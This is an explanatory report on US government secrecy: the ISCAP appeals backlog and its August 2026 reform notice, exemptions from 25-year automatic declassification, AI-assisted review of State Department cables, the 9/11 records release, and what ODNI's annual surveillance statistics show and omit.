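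FOIA requests can be slow too. According to the Reporters Committee's *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, the Defense Department took more than 260 days on average to answer "complex" requests in 2025, over 30 percent longer than the year before, and it granted fewer than 17 percent of requests in full. That grant rate covers requests of every kind, including those for unclassified records, so it doesn't show whether FOIA or declassification review is more likely to get classified information released.

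### The record and the queue

From 1996 through fiscal 2015, ISCAP reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, including 694 in full, according to Unredacted. Judges rejected the agency's claim in only about one in twenty of the decisions that Perlin collected. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ISCAP's counts documents rather than court decisions and includes those in which the panel restored only a single sentence. ISCAP's record suggests that agencies often refuse to release old documents that other national security officials consider harmless. It doesn't show that three quarters of all secrets are unnecessary, because requesters presumably appeal the refusals that look weakest to them, and many of the documents are decades old.

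The more recent results look similar. ISOO reports that in fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents. It released 20 of them in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret. The documents it released in full were mostly short and made up 140 of the 436 pages, while the partly released ones made up 258. One appeal, for Kennedy library papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961, led to the release of every document, all of which the government had previously withheld in full.

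ISCAP had about 1,200 appeals pending in fiscal 2024. At 14 decisions a year, it would need about 86 years to decide them all, even if nobody filed another. The rate varies widely from year to year, however (National Archives, 2023). The last column of the table divides 1,200 by the number of appeals decided.

| Year | Appeals decided | Documents | Pages | Years to clear 1,200 appeals at that rate |
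|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 214 | 600 |
| 2021 | 6 | 43 | 1,929 | 200 |
| 2022 | 21 | 137 | 1,791 | 57 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 14 | 33 | 436 | 86 |

The calculation gives 600 years using one year's figures and 57 using another's, so it should not be treated as a forecast. Many offices closed during the pandemic, along with the secure rooms where officials must read classified documents. Appeals also vary in size, and the 6 that the panel decided in 2021 had more pages in total than the 21 it decided in 2022.

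Many appeals also leave the queue without a ruling. In fiscal 2024 ISCAP closed 44 because the requester had withdrawn or the appeal didn't meet the rules. Counting the 14 it decided, 58 appeals left the queue and 34 new ones arrived, a net drop of 24. At that pace the queue would take about 50 years to empty. In practice it seems to have hardly changed, since ISOO still put the total at over 1,200 in August 2026.

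The panel also used to handle more documents: 2,400 through fiscal 2015, or roughly 120 a year, almost four times the 33 of fiscal 2024. ISOO has since released its fiscal 2025 report, so the 2024 figures are no longer the latest.

The panel weighs several factors in choosing which cases to hear, rather than taking them in order, so appellants have little idea when theirs will be heard.

### Why missed deadlines fill the docket

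More than half of the pending appeals were filed because an agency didn't answer in time, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by ISOO's director, Michael Thomas. In many of these cases nobody has made a first decision, so the appeals panel must start from the beginning.

Agencies rarely respond within a year, according to LLRX, an online journal about legal research and technology, which attributes the delays to scarce resources, competing priorities and poor review procedures. In fiscal 2024, the whole government had 97 full-time posts for mandatory review and only 23 more for declassification work connected with ISCAP.

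The 60-day window probably makes matters worse. A requester who gives a slow agency another six months loses the right to appeal its failure to respond, so anyone who knows the rules files as soon as the year is up, even if the agency is close to finishing. LLRX suggests making requesters wait two years before they can go directly to the panel, and then giving them 90 days to file.

Filing doesn't make the agency hurry either. According to LLRX's analysis of the appeals log in 2024, the panel was waiting for agencies to send records in 400 cases, 290 of which dated from before 2018. The analysis gives the total number of pending appeals as 1,195 in one place and 1,336 in another, so those 400 cases were about a third of the total.

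### The notice of August 2026

On August 17, 2026, Thomas signed a notice meant to address missed deadlines and agencies that ignore the panel's rulings (ISOO, 2026). The panel will periodically look for appeals that arose from an agency's silence and may vote to send them back. The agency then gets another year to make its first decision, or another 180 days to decide an internal appeal, plus 30 days for the paperwork. The case stays on the panel's docket in the meantime, and ISCAP staff will track whether the agency issues its decision.

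The panel could then spend its few meetings on disputes in which someone has defended the secrecy. But the requester may have to wait another year for an answer that the agency already owed. If the answer is no, the requester presumably has to appeal within the agency again before the case returns to the panel. The notice sets no penalty for an agency that misses the second deadline. LLRX had recommended penalties, but for agencies that are slow to send their records to the panel.

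The notice also makes the panel's rulings binding on future classification. Agencies must update their classification and declassification guides to reflect each ruling, apply the ruling in their own reviews, and tell the panel about other pending appeals that the ruling might affect. The panel doesn't have to follow the period of secrecy that a guide sets for information. Appellants can cite an earlier ruling that bears on their case.

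The effect of appeals on classification guides could matter far more than the number of appeals decided, because officials classify most documents by following a guide. If the appeals panel ruled that an AI model's hacking scores no longer needed protection, the agency would have to change the entry in its guide, and analysts who had never heard of the appeal would stop marking such scores Secret.

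The panel's founders wanted something like this. Roslyn Mazer, then its chair, said in 1999 that its decisions could affect "many thousands of documents" beyond those it saw. A writer for Unredacted who has filed many appeals saw little sign of this wider effect at the CIA or the Defense Department. He blamed the wording of the Obama administration's order, under which agencies "shall consider" the panel's decisions, and proposed requiring agencies to revise their manuals. ISOO has now required this by notice, but the order still contains the weaker phrase, and a reluctant agency might argue that a notice can't require more than the order does.

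The lack of written reasons is another obstacle. LLRX complains that the panel publishes no real opinion explaining why it released one passage and withheld another, and without reasons it is hard to tell what else a ruling applies to. Thomas promises that rulings will now include thorough directions on what agencies should change in their guides, that staff will ask for confirmation, and that ISOO's inspectors will check the guides. But the panel mostly rules on old documents, and a decision about a telegram from 1963 may not affect anything in a guide that analysts use today.

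### Rulings in 2026

It is too early to see the notice's effect, because an agency that gets a case back after a missed one-year deadline has until at least August 2027 to answer. The panel has been active, though, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*, a running list of its rulings. On August 31, 2026, the panel released 38 documents, dated 1950 to 1975, from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. That appeal had been waiting since fiscal 2008. The same day, the panel released a general's testimony to a Senate subcommittee about the US invasion of Grenada and seven documents from the Kennedy library with CIA telegrams about Indonesia and Czechoslovakia.

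The panel also ruled against some requesters. It upheld two CIA refusals to confirm or deny that records existed, one in January and one in August. In January and June it kept three documents entirely secret, including a 1963 telegram about human intelligence, which is information gathered from people.

The year's most prominent release had help from the White House. In June the Public Interest Declassification Board wrote to President Trump asking for the September 11 records, and the National Security Council then directed ISCAP to review them. On September 11, the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the government released a 7,000-word summary the 9/11 Commission had compiled from three years of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence report presidents receive each morning. It also released the commission's notes of interviews with five officials, including Condoleezza Rice and former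 CIA director George Tenet. The commission's interviews with Bill Clinton and Al Gore were not released, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026).

The board had campaigned for the records for nearly two decades, and the release came four years after its 2022 appeal for the summary. Erik Larson, an ordinary researcher, waited longer for a related document, the notes of the commission's interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney. His appeal dated from fiscal 2012, and the panel released a redacted version in November 2022, according to The Black Vault (2022), a website that collects declassified documents.

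### Who files the appeals

A few people filed most of the pending appeals. In LLRX's count for 2024, Allan Johnson, a retired Air Force officer who works as a historian, had 424 of the 1,195. William Burr of the National Security Archive had 269, and Peter Pesavento, a historian and author, had 127. These three men filed 69 percent of the appeals, and fifteen named people filed 88 percent. Most of them are historians, academics or authors, who can plan a book around a document that may take ten years to arrive. In LLRX's view, the delays and the arcane procedure largely keep journalists away.

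In practice, declassification review is a check on past programs. A person can request review of a document from last year, but the panel's recent rulings have mostly concerned events between the 1950s and 2001, and the officials responsible had usually left office by the time of the ruling. A ruling can still correct the historical record and embarrass an agency that kept a harmless page secret for 50 years, but it comes too late to stop or change the program the page describes.

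The small number of appellants also narrows the range of cases the panel decides, since three people's research interests can fill most of the docket. LLRX raises the question of whether one person should be able to file hundreds of appeals. Unredacted recommends that requesters restrain themselves and not appeal over a few missing sentences. A limit would be hard on researchers, though, because someone who expects to wait ten years for each answer has good reason to ask for everything at once.

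Officials with clearances can also appeal if they think their own agency has classified something wrongly, and they know things about current programs that historians can't. Their appeals seldom reach the panel, which received only one in fiscal 2024, from someone at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency exactly how to mark which portions of the information were secret.

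## When does a secret expire?

Under the Obama administration's order, a classified record of permanent historical value is automatically declassified at the end of the year in which it turns 25, even if nobody has asked for it or read it. In practice, many records stay closed long after that date because agencies hold exemptions for some of the information, several agencies may have to review the same page, and there are far more pages than the reviewers can get through.

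The Clinton administration introduced the rule in 1995, and later presidents kept it but allowed more delays. George W. Bush's 2003 order kept Clinton's three grounds for extra time and added four (David, 2013). Obama's order kept all seven with some changes. The rule applies only to records worth keeping permanently, and agencies can eventually destroy the rest. If an agency classified a permanent record about an AI model in 2026, the record would be due to open at the end of 2051.

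### Exemptions at 25, 50 and 75 years

An agency needs advance approval to keep information secret past 25 years. The agency head proposes to exempt specific information in one or more of nine categories, and ISCAP, the panel that also hears declassification appeals, can approve, change or reject the proposal. The agency must apply at least a year before the information is due to be declassified and describe the damage that releasing each item would do. It needs a new approval under stricter criteria to keep the information secret past 50 years, and another approval to keep it secret past 75 years.

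The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) lists the approvals in force on August 3, 2026, for 32 agencies, military commands and offices. The table shows how many of the 32 may use each exemption at each age.

| What the exemption protects | At 25 years | At 50 years | At 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sources and methods | 27 | 12 | 3 |
| Information that would help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction | 20 | 9 | 2 |
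| Codes and codebreaking | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| State-of-the-art technology in US weapon systems | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| War plans still in effect | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Relations with foreign governments | 26 | 12 | 3 |
| Protection of the president and other officials | 22 | 9 | 2 |
| Emergency plans and current weak points of systems and installations | 30 | 13 | 3 |
| Information that a statute or treaty bars agencies from releasing | 21 | 10 | 2 |

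Only seven of the 32 agencies have any approval to withhold records at 75 years: the CIA, the NSA, the Secret Service, the Mint, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, is the only one with approval in all nine categories at 50 years, and it has none at 75. Agencies also have separate exemptions at 50 years for the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. These counts don't measure how many pages each agency actually withholds.

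An agency that isn't on the list can't exempt any of its own information. The Commerce Department isn't on it, so its classified records should open at 25 years, except for passages that belong to an agency with an exemption. The newest entry is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which became eligible in 2025 when it turned 20. Reviewers must use each agency's current approved guide, and eleven of those guides date from 2018.

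An exemption can hold up in court after half a century. In *Novak v. CIA*, a daughter sought records of her mother's service at the CIA. The judge ruled that the records were exempt from automatic declassification despite their age, because the CIA had plausibly explained why they were still sensitive (Mulvey, 2026, *Court opinions issued Feb. 4, 2026*).

The CIA also relied on the CIA Act of 1949, which protects details about its staff and has no expiry date. A record can therefore be declassified after 25 or 50 years and still be released with staff names removed. The agency was less successful in citing privacy to withhold details about people who had never worked for it. The judge found that it had made no real effort to learn whether they were still alive, and gave it another chance to justify the withholding.

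### Pages with several owners

Suppose an embassy cable from 1999 quotes a CIA report and a message the NSA intercepted. The State Department can declassify its own sentences but not the other agencies', so it has to send the cable to both of them, which officials call a referral. Each agency reviews only its own information, and the cable can't be released in full until both have answered.

The National Archives holds many of these records by the time they are 25 years old, but it usually can't declassify them on its own. Under the federal regulations reproduced on CustomsMobile, the originating agency remains responsible for declassifying its information unless it delegates that power to the Archives. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes decades-long delays to this arrangement, since an agency that receives a file may refer parts of it to other agencies. According to the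 essay, it is not unusual for the State Department to clear a document and for the CIA then to insist on keeping it secret.

Agencies can shorten the process by waiving referrals. Since June 8, 2026, other agencies have been able to declassify most of the State Department's Confidential information from 2006 or earlier without asking the department first, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-03* (2026). The department still asks to review anything that reveals its confidential sources, mentions members of royal families or concerns certain nuclear negotiations, whatever its age. The waiver mainly covers the lowest level of classification, so a Secret cable from 1999 would apparently still go to the State Department for review.

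The 25-year rule doesn't apply to nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. Before a series of records can pass the final checks at the Archives' National Declassification Center, someone has to verify that it has gone through a review agreed with the Energy Department. Film, tape and other media that are hard or expensive to review can wait up to five more years, under a rule reproduced on FindLaw.

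### The backlog

When Obama took office, these reviews had left a backlog of about 400 million pages older than 25 years at the Archives. His order created the National Declassification Center and gave it until the end of 2013 to process them. In its first 18 months, the center finished less than 5 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Update from the National Declassification Center*. At that rate, the backlog would have taken more than 30 years. The center had opened 92 percent of the 18 million pages it had reviewed. Those may have been the easier pages, but the high share suggests that the review process caused more of the delay than the pages' contents did.

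The center then sped up. By August 2013 its staff and the agencies had finished a quality check of 278 million pages and had 79 million to go, according to infoDOCKET's *New from NARA* (2013). Checked pages were not automatically released, however. When about 90 percent of the backlog had been through some kind of review, the public could read 42 million pages, or roughly one in nine. Federal News Network reported that David Mengel, the center's deputy director, blamed the backlog on an ineffective process between the agencies and a lack of standard guidance.

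The size of today's backlog is unclear. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* (2026) announced that 107 entries had completed the process between April 7 and September 30, 2026, but an entry can be a whole series of records, so the count gives little indication of how many pages were involved. Some of the records may still need review under FOIA before anyone can read them, because a declassified page can contain personal data or other protected information. The National Declassification Center reported releasing close to 1.5 million pages in the first three quarters of 2025, according to *Federal Declassification Push*, a blog post by Casepoint, which sells document-handling software.

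ISOO counted only 390 full-time posts for automatic declassification across agencies in fiscal 2024. The latest page totals are from fiscal 2017, when agencies reviewed more than 83 million pages and declassified 46 million of them, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies with classified data seek automation to get ahead of digital records*. (The article's percentages seem to be the share that stayed secret.) If 390 people had to read 83 million pages in a year, each would have to read about 850 every working day, which leaves less than a minute per page. This is only a rough guide, because the staffing and page figures come from different years.

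### Email, cables and machines

Most of the records agencies have reviewed so far were on paper. Records from 2001 become 25 years old this year, and each year's batch from now on will contain more email. One email can exist in dozens of copies, and every reply may add information that belongs to another agency. If different reviewers handle the copies, one may black out a line that another releases.

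Agencies don't seem to publish how many classified emails, cables or presidential records are awaiting review, which makes it hard to plan for them. Agencies reported 49 million derivative classification decisions for fiscal 2017, which is the best clue to the volume. Many of the documents will not be worth keeping, but the permanent ones will be due for declassification around 2042. Mark Bradley, a former director of ISOO, described a "tsunami" of electronic records and told Federal News Network that the government had nowhere near enough reviewers. He wanted machines to both mark and declassify records.

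State Department officials told the Public Interest Declassification Board that the department had too many diplomatic cables for people to review. In 2022 the department began a trial in which AI assists the review, and in late 2023 it released the first records from the trial. By June 2024 the trial had covered 450,000 cables, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025). The report gives no error rate, and the board's report on the following year has no newer total. The department has also been testing a tool that matches FOIA requests, which suggests that it was satisfied with the first project.

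Without an error rate, nobody outside the department can tell whether the trial worked. The software can release a cable that still identifies an informant, or withhold one that is harmless. Officials will soon hear about an exposed informant but probably never about a cable wrongly withheld, so they have reason to set the software to withhold when in doubt. If it learns from past decisions, it will also copy the reviewers' caution.

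The board's report describes an April 2024 conference at which a panel concluded that both the government and the public would have to accept some errors. The panelists warned that even a "six sigma" system could make thousands of mistakes a year. Six sigma is an engineering standard of about three or four errors per million, or one or two wrong decisions in the State Department's 450,000 cables. At that rate, thousands of errors a year would require more than half a billion decisions, so the panel either expected that many or was using the term loosely. Real review software is likely to have a much higher error rate, because even experienced people disagree about what should stay secret.

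Some classification guides also contradict one another, and some agencies have started with that problem. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, merged 65 guides into one that its staff can search online, and removed conflicting instructions in the process. The Air Force is working on a tool called Battering Ram that converts guides into a form computers can read and flags contradictions between the guides and policy. The Energy Department uses AI tools to help staff spot nuclear secrets. In 2025 a university-affiliated laboratory told the Public Interest Declassification Board that it was testing AI models on real data to see which suited declassification, and the CIA demonstrated several of its own tools. The board's accounts of these projects contain no accuracy figures either.

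### Release ahead of the date

A president can order the release of almost any classified record at any time, and Congress can require a release by law. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which Congress created in 2000, asks them to do so most often. The president appoints five of its nine members, and House and Senate leaders appoint the other four. The board can recommend that a president declassify records of unusual public interest, and members of Congress can ask it to review particular records, but it can't declassify anything itself.

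The board's longest campaign concerned the September 11 attacks. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Backlogs, Bottlenecks, and Delay* (2025), the board recommended in 2008 opening the important records of the 9/11 Commission before the 25-year limit. The commission worked from 2002 to 2004, so most of its own papers will reach that limit between 2027 and 2029. Documents that agencies wrote in 2001 will reach it on December 31, 2026.

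In January 2026 the board held a public meeting at the Capitol and called for a review of every September 11 record that was still classified. Ezra Cohen, one of its vice chairs, expected little from the deadline alone. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruiting site for people with security clearances, he warned that the September 11 records were heading for delays at least as long as those over the Kennedy assassination records. ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, pointed out that the material included executive, legislative and private records, which follow different legal rules.

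The board then narrowed its request to the commission's summary of the President's Daily Briefs and the notes of its interviews with five officials. Reviewing the briefs themselves would have required several agencies to go through a large volume of very sensitive material. The summary would also help researchers identify and request particular briefs (Public Interest Declassification Board, 2026). In its June 30 letter to President Trump, the board offered to draft an executive order for a wider review (Public Interest Declassification Board, 2026). The government released both sets of records on September 11 but has not announced a government-wide review.

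On the same day, the CIA released 71 of the briefs, with heavy redactions. Its director, John Ratcliffe, called the release "an act of exceptional transparency", and the Associated Press' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026) reported his claim that it was the agency's largest single release of such briefs. The documents run from February 1998 to September 12, 2001. Although the commission's papers came out early, some of the briefs came out late, since by age alone those from 1998 should have opened at the end of 2023 unless an exemption covered them.

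Readers learned fairly little new about the attacks. In a brief of September 10, 1998, CIA analysts wrote that bin Laden preferred to strike in Washington and might send an aircraft full of explosives toward an American city. Most of the material confirmed what the commission had reported in 2004, according to Digi24's *Documente făcute publice de CIA conţin avertismente*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Independent. But the public can now compare the commission's account with some of the intelligence behind it.

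Relatives of the victims want more records released, including any on whether the attackers had ties to Saudi Arabia, and New York lawmakers from both parties have asked for certain phone records. Trump said on September 13 that he would look at the families' request (Erickson, Mikolajczak and Ljunggren, 2026, *Trump says he will consider request to release more 9/11 records*). The agencies have until the end of December to open their records from 2001 or claim exemptions for them, so it is too early to judge how the 25-year rule itself has worked.

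Earlier orders and laws on the September 11 attacks had not settled the matter. In 2021 President Biden ordered a review of documents about the attacks. *Executive Order 14040 of September 3, 2021* (2021), as reproduced by Visual Compliance, states the principle that information should not stay classified when the public interest outweighs the expected damage. The following year Congress told the director of national intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about the attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. That word left much of the decision with the agencies, and four years later the board was still asking for the same commission records.

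A stricter law covered the records on John F. Kennedy's assassination. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to collect them and open them by October 2017 at the latest, and only the president could postpone that deadline. Trump and Biden both postponed it for some of the records. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed an order to declassify the remaining records, along with those on the killings of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. In less than five months the government released more than 400,000 pages on the three men, according to Casepoint.

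That count overstates how much was new, because most of the collection on President Kennedy had been open for years and many of the pages replaced copies with a few words blacked out. Nobody seems to have published what the effort cost, which would be typical, since Bradley said that no one in the government could tell how much it spent on classifying and declassifying. But the work must have taken reviewers away from other records, because the government has so few reviewers.

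The order did not lead to a quick release of all the records either. In February 2025, the conservative legal group Judicial Watch sued the National Archives for every Kennedy record still unreleased. The Archives told the court that it had over six million pages to consider and could not fully predict when the records would come out. The six million figure probably covers the whole collection, not just the closed part.

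## What do published surveillance statistics show, and what do they leave out?

Every spring, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes how often the intelligence agencies used certain surveillance powers in the previous year. These figures are the most current official information the public regularly gets about a secret program, because declassification mostly reveals what programs did decades ago. They include how many foreigners the agencies target and how often officials search the collected messages for information about Americans, but not how many Americans' messages the agencies hold. They cover only the surveillance that a few statutes regulate, and for some time the FBI left some of its searches out of the count.

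### From a leak to a legal duty

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and obtaining foreigners' messages from American internet companies. Officials responded to the uproar by declassifying some facts about the programs. In June 2014 the director of national intelligence released the first statistical report on surveillance, which no law required.

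Congress then made publication a duty in three steps, which ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) describes:

- The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required figures on court orders, targets and searches about Americans, but exempted the FBI from the count of searches.
- The 2017 reauthorization of Section 702 added the number of criminal cases in which the government notified defendants that it would use such surveillance against them. It also added the number of ordinary criminal investigations of Americans that the FBI opened because of Section 702 material.
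- The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 required the FBI to report its searches every year. It also set a deadline of 180 days for reviewing important opinions of the surveillance court for release.

The FBI's figures were already public by 2024 because the director of national intelligence had chosen to declassify them, starting with those for 2021. The director must still declassify the statistics before the public can see them. Tulsi Gabbard did so for the thirteenth report, which ODNI released on April 1, 2026 (ODNI, 2026).

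### The figures for 2025

Most of the public argument concerns Section 702. Under this law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, approves broad categories of intelligence and the rules for handling it, usually for a year at a time. The agencies then choose foreign targets abroad and collect the targets' messages, including those exchanged with Americans, without individual warrants.

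| What ODNI counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets under Section 702 | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms about Americans: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms about Americans: FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| FBI searches for evidence it had to preserve or hand over in legal cases | 17 | 113 | 1,081 |
| Americans' identities the NSA revealed at another agency's request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |
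| Targets of individual surveillance orders based on probable cause | 759 | 602 | 606 |

The FBI's years run from December to November. An "American" in these counts can be a citizen, a permanent resident or a company.

The number of Section 702 targets was 89,138 in 2013 and has risen every year since except 2020, according to Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in January. The 2025 figure is almost four times the 2013 figure. The latest increase was about 20 percent, compared with 9 percent the year before, though ODNI called it "in line with" earlier ones. The surveillance court approved the use of Section 702 against drug trafficking in April 2025, which may explain part of the jump, but outsiders can't check because ODNI doesn't break the targets down by subject.

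The FBI's searches rose 34 percent, from 5,518 to 7,413, which ODNI described as having "increased slightly". They remain far below the 2023 level. The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own open national security investigations. These made up 3.67 percent of all targets in 2024 and 3.02 percent in 2025, or about 10,700 and 10,600 targets, so the FBI ran more searches on data from about the same number of targets.

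The near doubling in identities is probably not cause for alarm. NSA intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and a reader at another agency who needs the name can ask for it. Officials call this unmasking. ODNI attributes the 2025 increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure, and gives a similar explanation for the high figure in 2023. If so, that report must have contained roughly 11,000 identities, many of which may have been companies or email addresses that needed a warning.

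Without ODNI's explanation, a reader might reasonably have suspected from the total alone that officials were looking up political opponents. A less noticed figure, the number of Section 702 reports in which the NSA openly named at least one American, has risen steadily from 1,243 in 2023 to 2,000 in 2025. The unmasking count doesn't include identities that were never masked.

### What counts as one

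A target can be a person, a group or a foreign government. If analysts know that one man uses a phone and two email accounts, they count him as one target, but if they haven't connected the three, they count three targets. ODNI says this reduces the risk of understating the number of people. Counting this way can also overstate that number, and an organization with many members may count as one target, so the figure of 349,823 targets is not a count of people.

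Searches are even harder to add up. When the CIA searches the contents of messages for an American's email address, ODNI counts the address once, however often analysts use it. The NSA counts every address its lawyers approve, even if nobody ever searches for it. But when the NSA searches only metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, each search counts separately. Fifteen searches for one phone number count as one if they cover message contents and as fifteen if they cover only metadata. The NSA's 8,328 metadata searches in 2025 can't sensibly be added to the 7,724 search terms in the table.

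ODNI writes that its "methodology for counting does not change", but later in the same document it says that the FBI began removing duplicates with the figures for 2022. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* gives about 204,000 searches for the year ending in November 2022, and then about 119,000 for 2022, as though the number had fallen again. The two figures seem to be the same year counted in two ways.

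The FBI's method can also inflate its count. Its agents sometimes run many searches together in what the bureau calls a batch job, and if one name in a batch of fifty belongs to an American, the system records fifty searches about Americans. The FBI reported 3,486 approved batch searches in 2025, equal to nearly half its total of 7,413, so an unknown share of that total may concern foreigners. A yearly count of classified AI systems would also depend on what counts as one system.

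### What nobody counts

The largest gap is the number of Americans whose messages the government holds because they wrote to or heard from a foreign target. The government acknowledges that this "incidental" collection, as it calls it, includes many messages, but it has refused lawmakers' requests for even a rough estimate.

Goitein tries to estimate the total size of the collection. A 2011 surveillance court opinion put it at more than 250 million internet transactions a year, the most recent total made public. Because there were more than three times as many targets by 2024 as in 2013, she reasons that the yearly total is probably near one billion and must include millions of messages involving Americans. Her estimate assumes that each target still yields about as many messages as before. Nobody outside the government can verify this, though people do send more messages now than in 2011.

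ODNI does count contacts for some smaller programs. Under the law on business records, the government had three targets in 2025 and obtained 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers belonging to them and their contacts. In 2024 it had five targets and obtained 63,260 identifiers. These figures don't separate Americans from foreigners, and an email address often doesn't reveal its owner's nationality. The count is still a far better measure of the surveillance's reach than the number of targets, but there is no equivalent for Section 702.

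Much surveillance abroad is missing from the annual count of targets because it falls outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that includes Section 702. When the NSA collects messages overseas between a foreign target and an American, it generally acts under a presidential order, *Executive Order 12333*, with no statute or court involved. Some published totals combine this surveillance with other kinds. For example, agencies received 14,174 requests to unmask Americans in 2025 and approved 13,380. These figures cover intelligence from any source, but ODNI doesn't break them down by legal authority, and one agency's numbers were missing.

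Critics say the FBI's count also omits searches it should have included. One FBI system let staff viewing a foreign target's messages choose one of the target's contacts from a list and see only the messages with that person. If the contact was an American, the filter worked much like a search for that American. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that Justice Department lawyers became concerned about the filter around August 2024, and that the department's inspector general later reported that the FBI had not tracked its use, so the number of these searches is unknown.

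Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CyberScoop that most of the missing searches would probably have complied with the rules, since staff were narrowing results they were already allowed to see. He conceded that there is no data to confirm this. Even if he is right, the missing searches weaken any claim about how far the FBI's use of the database has fallen.

### Companies, budgets and court opinions

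American phone and internet companies can also publish how many national security orders they receive, but the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires them to use broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. A company that received no orders can report the same range as one that received 400.

Since 2007, the law has also required the director of national intelligence to publish the total that Congress appropriated for national intelligence after each fiscal year ends. The Pentagon publishes a separate total for military intelligence. These two totals show whether spending is rising, but not which agency received the money or whether it paid for satellites, informants or software.

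Court opinions are far more informative than the annual statistics, which would record the following two cases only as denials. In January 2025, the surveillance court turned down an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power was using each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor. In February, the court refused the government's first application to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not explicitly include the stricter standard the law sets for information about Americans. The government amended the rules and got approval in April.

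The government published that year's opinions on time, though some only just. It released the February refusal on the 180th day and the main annual opinion on the 178th. The next annual opinion, which the court signed on March 17, 2026, was due by September 13. It was still secret on October 27, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

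The public knows about that ruling from press reports and remarks by senators. The judge reportedly decided that using a filter to pick out one American's messages is a search of that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the tools. The court still approved another year of surveillance, and the Justice Department is reportedly appealing. The chair and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the ruling to be published by mid-May. In a letter of October 26, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding "serious abuses" while it sought to renew the law.

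Laperruque (2026), who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, makes a similar accusation in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* He points out that analysts who used the filters avoided both the audits and the annual count. Meanwhile, officials were telling Congress that the FBI's searches complied with the rules about 99 percent of the time, a figure that can only cover the searches the FBI logged.

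### Did the numbers change anything?

The FBI's searches are the best test, because the figure became central to the 2024 reform. The bureau reported up to 3.4 million searches about Americans in the year to November 2021, and 94 percent fewer the next year, counted the same way. But the decline began before the public had seen any figure. The FBI had changed its practices in the summer of 2021, after a surveillance court judge and the Justice Department's inspector general accused it of abuse, so insiders who could read the files deserve most of the credit.

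Publication probably mattered more in Congress. Lawmakers and campaigners now had a yearly figure to argue over whenever Section 702 was due to expire. In 2023 all five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, supported renewing the law with changes, and a majority wanted court review of searches about Americans, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Congress refused to require that review. The Senate defeated a warrant requirement and then passed the 2024 act by 60 votes to 34, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

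The act instead requires FBI staff to write down a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American. Justice Department lawyers must audit every search. The act also bans most searches only for evidence of ordinary crimes. Several of these rules already existed inside the FBI. The reported number of searches then fell by another 90 percent, from 57,094 to 5,518. Gerstell thinks the reforms had a "dramatic effect" and noted that official reviewers had wondered whether the FBI had become too cautious.

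Critics reply that a lower number shows little beyond a drop in recorded searches. A total doesn't show whom the FBI searched for or whether it had a good reason. The oversight board's staff counted 839 "sensitive" searches in 2025, which concerned journalists, politicians, candidates and religious groups. That was more than three times the number for 2024, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), while all FBI searches rose by only about a third. Some of the 839 may have been justified, for instance if a foreign government was trying to hack a candidate's email, but the annual report doesn't give readers enough information to raise the question.

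The FBI's figures now include some of the missing information because the 2024 act requires it to estimate how many search terms were for people it was investigating (3,934 in 2025) and how many were meant primarily to protect the person, such as a possible victim of a hacking attack (786). If those groups don't overlap, about 2,700 of the 7,413 terms fit neither description. Part of that remainder exists because the FBI began tracking purposes only on January 1, a month into its reporting year, and left out searches whose purpose the user wasn't sure about. The remainder is still more useful than the total because members of Congress can use it to decide what to ask about.

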